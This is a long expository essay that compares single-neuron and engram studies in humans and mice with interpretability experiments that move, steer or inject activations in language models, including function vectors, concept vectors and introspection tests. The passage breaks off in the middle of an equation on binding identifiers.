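Nearly all recordings of single human neurons come from patients who need electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, but surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. If scans don't locate that tissue, surgeons implant electrodes and monitor the patient for up to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains how researchers record neurons during this time. Wires 40 micrometres wide protrude from the electrode tips and pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. One wire usually picks up several neurons, which software separates by the shape of their spikes. In one 16-minute recording with 17,439 spikes, researchers needed this sorting to see that one neuron,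 which produced only 1 percent of the spikes, responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal.

To find out what the neurons respond to, researchers show the patient about 100 pictures of relatives, celebrities, landmarks and animals, six times each. The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, is essential for remembering events. Some of its neurons, called concept cells, respond to one person or thing in whatever form it appears. The most famous one responded to seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people and things. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) describes another that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

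Roy takes such findings as evidence for "grandmother cells", single neurons that each encode one concept. Rey and colleagues reject the idea of one cell per concept. They cite estimates that up to a million of the region's roughly one billion neurons help represent a given concept, and that each neuron may help represent 50 to 150 different people or objects. These are upper bounds, but if they are even roughly right, someone who knew that one neuron had fired would also need to know which other neurons were active to be sure whom the patient had in mind.

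### One person in two stories

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested context most directly, in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. They recorded 737 units from the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients in 21 sessions. A unit is either a single neuron or a few that the software couldn't separate. For each session they chose two people, at least one of whom had made a neuron fire, and wrote two stories about each. Every story had a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu Waterfalls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who admires the narrator's shirt. In five sessions they instead kept a place the same and changed the person. The patients learned all four stories and retold them 10 to 15 times.

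The researchers counted each unit's spikes in the half second after its response began. They used a two-way analysis of variance to test whether the counts differed between the two people, and separately between the stories, by more than trial-to-trial variation would explain. At a significance threshold of 0.01, the counts differed between the people for 33 units, and only one of these also had counts that differed between the stories. A typical unit fired about 5 times a second at rest and about 25 times a second when the television host Diego Topa appeared, in both of his stories.

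The results were similar when patients retold the stories without seeing the photograph of the person that both stories had used. This suggests the neurons were not just responding to the picture. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 units during retelling. Sixteen still fired differently for different people, and none of the 22 fired differently for different stories.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Rey and colleagues therefore also used an equivalence test, which tries to rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin, and it succeeded in at least 95 percent of cases. The margin, in standard deviations of the spike count, depends on the number of trials $n$ and on the accepted error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

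$$d_0 = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2}{n}},$$

where the $z$ values are cut-offs from the normal distribution. With 15 trials per story and conventional error rates of 5 and 20 percent, the margin is about 1.1 standard deviations. The test is therefore good evidence that strongly responding neurons didn't fall silent in one of the stories, but their firing could still have changed moderately.

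The researchers also trained a decoder on all the units in each session. On average it identified the person in 84 percent of trials and the story in 46 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent for each. When it had to choose among all four stories, it was right 39 percent of the time. A decoder that recognised the person 84 percent of the time and then guessed between that person's two stories would score

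$$0.84 \times 0.5 = 0.42,$$

so this decoder seems to have found nothing in the spike counts that separated the stories.

There could still be rare neurons that respond only to one episode, such as meeting Jackie Chan at the waterfalls. None of the 704 remaining units distinguished the stories while patients were learning them. If one neuron in a thousand responded to any given story, the researchers should have found about three among these units, and the chance of finding none was only 6 percent. If the rate were one in ten thousand, the chance of finding none was about 75 percent.

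Other researchers believe they have found neurons of this kind. They asked patients to imagine unique episodes and later retrieve them, and reported that some hippocampal neurons were active both times for a specific episode. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object that this study compared only one trial of each kind and didn't include two episodes with the same person, so the neurons may have been responding to a person or object in the episode. Their objection is fair, although Quian Quiroga also worked on the four-story study and is defending its conclusion.

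The patients could tell the stories apart, so something in their brains must have differed between them. Rey and colleagues suggest that a memory of meeting someone at a waterfall activates one group of neurons for the person and another for the waterfall. A different story about the same person would activate the person's group along with other groups. On this account, each group represents the same thing in every story, and the combination of groups identifies the episode.

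Context can still affect which neurons fire. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite a study in which neurons that responded to a particular person fired again when a pronoun referred to that person. So the word "she" can activate different neurons in different sentences, while each neuron indicates the same person every time it fires.

A neuron's responses can also change with experience. When researchers repeatedly pair a picture that makes a neuron fire with one that doesn't, the neuron may start responding to both within hours. This may be why a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another neuron responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. It could represent the actor, aeroplanes or a memory of watching the film. Labelling it after the first picture that made it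 fire would hide this uncertainty.

### Place cells in a new environment

In rodents, context has a much larger effect on hippocampal neurons. A place cell fires when the animal crosses a particular spot, even after the lights go out. If researchers move the animal to another enclosure, the cell may fire at an unrelated spot or stop firing, a change known as remapping. Researchers therefore need to know which enclosure the animal is in to work out its location from the cell's firing.

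*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compares place cells to pointers without content of their own, which the brain assigns to locations as the animal explores. Human concept cells, by contrast, already respond to particular concepts before a new episode begins.

The separation between environments is especially clear in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only a few percent of cells are active in any one place. According to *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014), repeated visits to one environment activate largely the same dentate cells, while different environments activate different ones, and so can different tasks in the same environment. If two environments each activate 6 percent of the cells independently,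 we would expect $0.06 \times 0.06 = 0.0036$ of all cells, or 0.36 percent, to be active in both by chance. Experiments with pairs of distinct chambers have found about as much overlap as expected by chance.

It isn't clear that humans and rodents differ this much. The patients were in hospital hearing about familiar people, whereas the rodents moved through physical spaces. Rey and colleagues also couldn't tell which part of the hippocampus each wire had reached, so they may have recorded few dentate cells. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need similar tasks in both species.

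### What concept cells do overnight

Niediek and colleagues asked whether concept cells replay an episode during sleep. Seventeen patients learned illustrated stories in the evening, each built from 6 to 12 pictures that had made their neurons fire that morning. They recounted each story's pictures in order six times before bed. Over 40 nights, the researchers followed 1,415 units, of which 339 responded to at least one picture. They excluded 25 units that responded to several pictures. Of the remaining 314 selective units, they counted as concept cells only the 86 that also responded to the written name of what their picture showed.

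In deep sleep, pairs of hippocampal concept cells tended to fire together. The correlation between their spike counts was 0.039, compared with 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. During ripples, which are short bursts of fast hippocampal activity, the correlation was 0.182 for concept cells and 0.040 for unresponsive neurons, though the concept cell figure comes from only 13 pairs.

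The order of firing didn't match the order of the story. In deep sleep, 28 pairs of selective hippocampal neurons fired with a consistent delay. In 11 of them, the neuron whose picture came earlier in the story fired first, compared with 14 expected by chance. If the pairs are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for this proportion is roughly 22 to 59 percent, which rules out a strong tendency to follow the story's order but not a weak one. In rodents, by contrast, place cells tend to fire during sleep in the order in which the animal visited their preferred spots.

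The evidence that the joint firing reflects the story's contents is weaker than the comparison with unresponsive neurons suggests. Each story used all the pictures that had produced a selective response, so the researchers had no concept cells for things outside the story to compare. Pairs of selective neurons that fired together more during retelling also tended to do so during deep sleep, with a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between retelling and the period before learning was 0.22, which wasn't statistically significant but came from about half as many pairs. Some of the joint firing may therefore have existed before the patients learned the story.

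If the findings hold up, the activity of concept cells during sleep indicates who and what was in an episode, but not the order of events. Similarly, adding the vectors for Mary and John without their roles gives the same result whether Mary loves John or John loves Mary. The order may be stored elsewhere. Niediek and colleagues mention a study that found sequences specific to particular memories in the human temporal neocortex.

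### Switching a memory on with light

Researchers have to intervene on a group of neurons to find out what it does. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, did this in mice using *c-fos*, a gene that switches on in recently active neurons. They modified the mice so that active dentate cells also produced a channel that opens in blue light and makes the cell fire. The drug doxycycline in the mice's food blocked this labelling, and the researchers removed it only when they wanted to label active cells.

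The mice first got used to chamber A. The researchers then gave them foot shocks in chamber B and labelled the cells that were active there. Back in chamber A, where the mice had never been shocked, the researchers switched the light on and off through an optical fibre and measured how much of the time the mice froze, which mice do when they are afraid.

| Group | Number of mice | Cells labelled | Freezing in A with the light on |
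|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 12 | Active around the time of the shocks in B, on one side of the brain | About 15% |
| Shorter labelling period | 5 | The same, with fewer unrelated cells | About 25% |
| Both sides of the brain | 6 | The same as the main group, but on both sides | About 35% |
| No shock | 12 | Active in B, where the mice received no shock | No increase |
| No light-sensitive channel | 12 | The same as the main group, but with only a fluorescent protein | No increase |
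| Neutral chamber | 5 | Active in chamber C, before shocks in B | No significant increase |

Mice that return to a chamber where they received shocks typically freeze about 60 percent of the time, which is more than even the strongest effect here. The controls show that neither the light itself nor activating just any dentate cells caused the freezing. The last group also had a fear memory, but the light activated cells from a chamber other than the one where the mice were shocked. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory* describes a later experiment with the same basic design, in which light again caused freezing only in mice with the light-sensitive channel.

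### What freezing reveals about content

The labelled cells might have reminded the mice of chamber B, or they might simply have triggered fear. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) helped to separate these explanations in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* by labelling cells before the mice had anything to fear. The researchers labelled the dentate cells that were active while the mice explored chamber A. The next day they gave the mice shocks in chamber B while using light to reactivate those cells. When the mice returned to A, they froze significantly more than before, although they had never been shocked there and the light was off. They didn't freeze more than usual in chamber C.

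This first experiment used eight mice with the light-sensitive channel and six without it. In a second experiment, the mice also visited C before the shocks. Eleven had the channel and received light during the shocks, nine had the channel but received no light, and twelve lacked the channel. Only the group of eleven froze more in A, and light also made that group freeze about 25 percent of the time in a fourth chamber, D. In other mice, the researchers labelled the cells from C instead, and these mice froze in C and not in A. In a further test with two connected chambers, mice avoided the one whose cells the researchers had labelled.

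A general alarm signal wouldn't explain why the mice feared A specifically. The activity that A had produced evidently kept some connection with A when light produced it in B. Ramirez and colleagues believe that the light made the mice recall A while they felt the shock. A simpler possibility is that the mice learned that activity in these cells predicts a shock, and then froze in A because A activated the same cells. This wouldn't require them to remember anything about A while they were in B, and earlier work had shown that animals can learn to treat stimulation of a nerve pathway into the dentate gyrus as a warning signal.

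Freezing also reveals little about what the cells represent, because a mouse would freeze in the same way whether they represented the whole chamber, its smell or the feel of its floor.

When Ramirez and colleagues repeated the procedure in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, the mice didn't acquire a false memory. The groups of cells active in two chambers overlapped by 30 percent in CA1, compared with about 1 percent in the dentate gyrus. The researchers suggested that CA1 might rely more on the timing of spikes, which the light doesn't reproduce. The pulse rate may matter too. According to *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, later studies found that 4 pulses a second reactivate CA1 memory cells more effectively than the 20 used in the original dentate experiments. *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning*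 describes CA1 cells, labelled during the shocks, that triggered freezing in a different chamber. The failure to create a false memory therefore doesn't show that the CA1 cells carried no information about the chamber.

Results may also depend on how many cells researchers activate. Ramirez and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers labelled cells throughout the forebrain and activated them with a drug for much longer. Those mice showed more fear only when they were in the chamber where they had been shocked and the cells labelled in the other chamber were artificially activated.

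### Decoding a signal and using it

Unlike recordings alone, the mouse experiments provide evidence that the rest of the brain responds to the cells in question. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the common assumption that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Researchers usually prefer simple linear decoders, which add up weighted signals much as a neuron might. But even a linear decoder can use differences in activity that the brain ignores.

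In one brain-imaging study, researchers decoded the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Higher accuracy therefore didn't identify the specialised area. Failed decoding can also mislead. In monkeys, researchers couldn't decode the identity of faces from brain scans of an area where recordings show that single neurons strongly represent it. A link between decoding and behaviour strengthens the case that the brain uses the decoded information, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough, because activity can correlate with the information that guides behaviour without the brain using that activity.

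The decoder's 84 percent accuracy shows that the spike counts contained information about the person, not that the patients used those neurons to retell the story. Its 46 percent accuracy for the four stories doesn't rule out information in a form it couldn't decode. In an experiment that Roy recounts, patients saw two overlapping pictures and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the display according to the firing of four neurons. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. This shows that the computer could use the neurons' activity, but not whether or how the patients' own brains used it.

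### How far the comparison with artificial networks goes

Human recordings cover a tiny sample of neurons compared with recordings from an artificial network. Sessions in the study of the four stories averaged 35 units. If one neuron in a thousand responds to a given person, a session has about a 3.5 percent chance of including such a neuron, so researchers first try a hundred pictures and then build the experiment around the few that a neuron responds to. These pictures mostly show familiar people and places, and Rey and colleagues don't know whether neurons would respond as independently of context to someone the patient had only just met.

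A concept cell is more like a single unit or direction in a network than a whole activation, so its stability across stories doesn't show that the larger pattern around it is stable. Reactivating a group of labelled cells with light is closer to steering than to transplanting an activation. A transplant copies a complete list of numbers exactly, while light makes the labelled cells fire at a rhythm the researcher chooses and leaves the rest of the brain responding to the chamber the mouse is actually in.

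## Moving activations from one prompt to another

In an artificial network, researchers can choose which prompt receives a copied activation and run that prompt again without the copy for comparison. They can copy everything the network has computed at one position, or only the output of a single attention head. They can also add a direction obtained by averaging over many prompts.

### The steps of a transplant

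Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents the task of giving a word's opposite. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt that demonstrates the task and ends with a new word, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", then chooses which activations to copy, at which layer and token. Copying the whole residual stream at the last arrow is more likely to change the answer than copying one head's output, but it also moves everything else the network has stored there. A change caused by one head's output is therefore easier to interpret.

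The target prompt should lack the information that the copied activation might supply. "House → cold, eagle → small, clean →" has the same answers and the same last word, but its examples no longer show opposites. If $h$ is the activation that the researcher copies into this prompt, its effect on the right answer is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{target}, h) - P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{target}).$$

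A positive $\Delta P$ doesn't show that $h$ represents the task. The source prompt also ended with "clean", so $h$ may contain the answer "dirty". Averaging the activation over source prompts with many different last words removes most of the information specific to any one answer. The researcher can also copy an activation from a prompt that has the same answer but a different task, such as translating the French word "sale". If this raises the probability of "dirty" just as much, the effect probably comes from the answer, not the task.

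Other controls check the procedure itself. Putting the target's own activation back should change nothing. Inserting a random vector of the same length shows how much a random change of that size would affect the answer.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used transplants to look for a vector that represents a whole task. For each task $t$, they averaged every attention head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated the task. They copied these averages, one head at a time, into prompts with shuffled example answers, and ranked the heads by how much they raised the probability of the correct answer across many tasks. In GPT-J they kept the top 10 of 448 heads. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of these heads and $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the function vector is

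$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t_{\ell j}.$$

In prompts with no examples, adding $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures count only words that the model got right when given ten examples.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x within five tokens in 0.3 percent of cases without the vector and 67.7 percent with it. The vector even raised the rate from 2.4 to 52.7 percent after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". Its effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers further computation rather than supplying the answer directly.

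Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors are portable and robust to changes in context. They inserted the vectors into varied prompts but always extracted them from the same kind of prompt, a list of worked examples. A model might produce a different vector for the same task if the prompt presented the task in another way.

### The same task in another format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) varied the source prompts. It took seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms, translation, and cause and effect, and presented each in three formats: lists of English examples, lists of French examples, and English multiple-choice questions. It used 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, and ran them through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

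The direction of a function vector depended more on the format of the prompts than on the relation. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from multiple-choice prompts and the other from lists. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

The researchers then looked for heads that were less sensitive to format. For each head, they compared its outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether pairs with the same relation were more similar, whatever their formats. They added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to form a concept vector. In all four models, none of the top five heads for concept vectors was among the top five for function vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two lists shared only one head even when each contained 50.

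One of their examples shows how differently the two kinds of vector behave. A prompt mixed English antonyms with translations from English into French and ended with the word "salty". Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation, whose first token had a probability of 49 percent, while "sweet" had 2 percent. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats:

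| Source of the antonym vector | Largest increases with the function vector | Largest increase with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Lists in French | "su", 31 points, and "dou", 27 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are presumably the start of the French words "sucré" and "doux". In the multiple-choice prompts, the model had to answer with a letter in brackets, such as "(d)", so the function vector from those prompts made it open a bracket even in a prompt with no options. The vector from English lists seems to have meant something closer to "antonym, as an English word" than just "antonym". A researcher who had tested only that vector would have seen "sweet" rise by 56 points and might have concluded that it just meant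 "antonym".

Function vectors have stronger effects when the formats match, while concept vectors have smaller but more consistent effects across formats. Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but unable to introduce a new one.

Concept vectors are stable partly because Opiełka and colleagues selected the heads for their stability across these same three formats. In a more independent test, they added a concept vector from English antonym prompts to a prompt that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English. The vector pushed the model toward Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). As with the rule in Kaplan's account of "I", the instruction "give the opposite" seems to have stayed the same while the new prompt determined the language.

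As with Mary's two roles in Smolensky's code, vectors with a low cosine can still have something in common, and later layers can use it. Opiełka and colleagues also copied the outputs of single heads between formats, into prompts whose examples no longer showed the relation. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in English lists by up to 23 points, and outputs from French lists raised it by up to 41. The most effective heads were mostly function-vector heads and never concept-vector heads. Transfer in the reverse direction was much weaker. Outputs from lists raised the probability of the right answer in multiple-choice prompts by at most 2 points.

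### Four tests of one attention head

A function vector is an average over many prompts and several heads. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether individual heads carry a computation from one prompt to another. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Researchers often assign a head a role if removing it harms the task, a probe can decode relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a fourth test, which transplants the head's activation into a different prompt.

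His main example uses questions such as "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?", which Qwen answers by adding, and the same questions with "before" in place of "after", which require subtraction.

| Test | What Quirke did | Result for clock times in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the outputs of five selected heads to zero | The right answer's log-probability fell by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question |
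| Decodability | Trained a simple classifier on the outputs of selected heads | It recognised the kind of question in 77 to 91 percent of cases across Qwen's sets of heads |
| Same-prompt repair | Removed the most important head, then restored its output at the prompt's tokens | This repaired 0.82 of the damage |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Copied that head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question | The source answer's log-probability rose by 1.209 |

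In the example above, the last result would mean that "8:00" became about 3.4 times as likely in the subtraction question, since $e^{1.209} \approx 3.35$. This is weak evidence that the head carries "add", because the head evidently passed on something broad about the source prompt. Quirke also copied its output from a question that required the same operation as the target but differed in other ways, and this raised the source answer by even more, 1.338, or a factor of about 3.8. Answers in impossible formats became more likely too. The head is in the network's first layer, where attention can read only the embeddings, so it was perhaps never a likely place to find a chosen operation.

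The other heads Quirke tested this way also failed. Restoring their outputs repaired 83 to 104 percent of the damage, but copying those outputs into another prompt had almost no effect, moved the answer in the wrong direction, or had no more effect than the controls.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the moved activations contained too little information about the operation to transfer it. The classifier recognised the kind of question in 93 percent of cases from the combined outputs of the five heads that Quirke selected for dates in Mistral. But when given only the output of the most important of these heads, it told "before" from "after" in just 56 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent.

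Quirke's experiment on longer calculations avoids this problem. Qwen had to solve expressions such as $(7+2) \times 3$ and $(7-2) \times 3$. The average difference between its states for plus and minus separated the two operations well. When he added this difference while the model was answering, the model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 trials in each direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate in each direction therefore extends up to about 11 percent. One direction is weaker evidence because the added vector hardly changed the model's output.

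Failed transplants might only show that the method is too weak, so Quirke also ran positive controls. In Qwen, a function vector for a comparison task raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80 percent when the prompt didn't specify the task. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at 0 with the same vector. He also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract single digits. In one of them, a single state carried the operation, and adding the difference vector raised the rate of switched answers from 4 to 94 percent, compared with at most 33 percent for random vectors.

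An explicit cue in the prompt doesn't always determine the output. Adding an antonym vector made GPT-J produce antonyms in about half of cases despite the word "synonym" in the prompt, although Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every new token. The two experiments also differ in their models and tasks, so it isn't clear why only one vector overrode the cue.

Quirke leaves open whether these models have a portable state for the operation. He ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. He also tested mainly individual heads, so he could have missed an operation that several heads and MLPs represent together.

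Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, found one operation that did transfer, in the same Qwen model. The model had to give the next or previous item in a sequence, for example among the integers from 0 to 15 or the letters from a to p. For each integer $x$, Shan calculated the difference between two states of the residual stream,

$$\Delta(x) = h(\text{previous}, x) - h(\text{next}, x),$$

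and added it to the model's state while it was looking for the letter after a different position in the alphabet. For instance, the difference for 3 went into the question about "i". If $\Delta(3)$ contains "go back instead of forward", the answer should shift from "j" to "h".

On average, the intervention moved the model 55 percent of the way from one answer to the other, measured in log-probabilities. Random vectors of the same length moved it about 3 percent, but differences for the wrong pair of operations moved it 29 percent, so about half of the effect wasn't specific to this operation. Of 36 combinations of wording, sequences and operations, this was the only one that passed in two separate rounds. But the model often wasn't reliable enough at the task for a test, so only 12 combinations qualified in the first round and 6 in the second.

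### Injecting a concept

In these experiments, the answer to a task shows whether something has carried over. Researchers can also ask the model about the vector they have added. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, called this concept injection and tried it on Anthropic's Claude models. To build a vector for a word $w$, he recorded the residual stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about $w$" and subtracted the average for other words:

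$$v_w = h(w) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(w_i).$$

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added $v_w$ from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial succeeded only if the model said it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials.

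When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose right answer was "no". Random vectors had to be much stronger to produce any reports, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

The vector for "bread" therefore sometimes keeps enough of its content for the model to name bread in a conversation about something else. The 20 percent figure doesn't measure how often the content survives, because a concept can affect a reply without the model reporting it. After Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Reports also depend on the surrounding prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of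 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

### Noticing an injection and naming it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) later repeated the experiment in two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Neither model reported a thought when there was no injection. Qwen detected up to 53.9 percent of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 13.9 percent of the concepts correctly. When it named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8 percent of the time.

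If the models had vaguely recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to those concepts. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it. When a model does name the concept correctly, the process may be simpler, since adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread. Consistent with this, the models named the concept correctly much less often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer.

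*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found that Gemma 3 27B uses largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injected concept and naming it. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. The same injected vector can therefore have a large or small effect on the model's reports, depending on a part of the network that isn't specific to the concept.

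In smaller models, the injection may simply make the model more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and found that a general shift toward "yes" explained the whole effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for the original question in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model could judge which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Even the large Qwen model, at one strong setting, answered "yes" 16.3 percent of the time when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

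In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens and asked three small models to identify the token rather than answer yes or no. On average, the models were right 44 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, but the researchers had chosen concepts on which each model did well. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below 10 percent, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the disturbance. When nothing was injected, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of runs with one set of labels.

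Even when a model correctly reports that something is unusual, the report might not be about its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which only the prompt's text pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often classified these prompts as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

A steering vector's effect can also change with the wording of the question. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers injected concepts into a model that handles images and text, and added a second direction to encourage it to report injections. With one prompt, the model reported injections in 80 percent of trials and gave a false alarm for one of 12 neutral images. With another prompt, the same direction at the same strength produced false alarms in 83 percent of trials, with the model reporting thoughts such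 as "apple" and "happiness". *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a document about introspection reduced Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, although it helped Qwen-32B. A label such as "the direction for reporting injected thoughts" may therefore be accurate for only some prompts.

### Contents that many operations can use

If a vector represents France, replacing it with the vector for China should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tested this in Claude models. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once.

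To find suitable vectors, the researchers estimated how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the network's final state at the same and later positions $t'$. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the network's last step gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "France" now or later. As with concept vectors, the method selects for directions that work in many contexts, here through averaging. This doesn't guarantee that the model will use the same direction for questions about capitals and questions about continents.

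The researchers measured how much of the "France" and "China" directions each state contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the state alone. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 swaps, covering 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. In 76 of them, or 40 percent, the new top answer fitted the swapped concept, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. They tended to fail when the original state contained little of the direction they were meant to replace.

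A swap can also change a concept that the model uses without mentioning it. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 first has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 70 percent of the time. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did, which suggests that the network worked out the number from the animal, rather than the "spider" direction already containing the number 8.

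In another example, Sonnet 4.5 was writing the second line of a couplet and its state contained the planned rhyme "fight". When the researchers replaced this with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word had influenced the word before it, much as Bratman expects an intention to shape earlier steps. The researchers didn't make the rhyme harder to reach, so the example can't show whether the model would have kept its plan.

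They also split concept vectors, built in the same way as Lindsey's, into a part that a few of these word directions could describe and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance. They tested both parts on a task in which the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the first part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same overall strength did so in only 5 percent. Most of what a researcher injects as "bread" may therefore have little to do with the model's ability to say that it is thinking about bread. The word directions also accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance in the model's ordinary activations. This may be an underestimate, because the method finds directions only for single-token concepts.

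Even this small part of an activation isn't used in everything the model does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The researchers could read "Spanish" from the activations about equally often in all of these tasks, so they couldn't have learned from that alone which tasks depended on it.

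## What can go wrong when an activation is moved

When a researcher copies an activation into a new prompt and the answer changes, the change may have a cause other than the content the activation had in its old prompt. The activation may only have pointed to a place in the old prompt, and it now points to whatever occupies that place in the new one. The copying may also have triggered a part of the network that does nothing in normal runs. If the activation is copied into a different model, that model may not be able to use it at all.

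### Identifiers that bind words together

A model that reads where Alice and Bob live has to remember which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with binding identifiers, which work like matching tags. Alice and France get one tag, Bob and Thailand get another, and the model answers a question about Bob by looking for the country with Bob's tag. In their account, the network adds the tag to the word's own representation. For country $a$ with tag $k$, the state is

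$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

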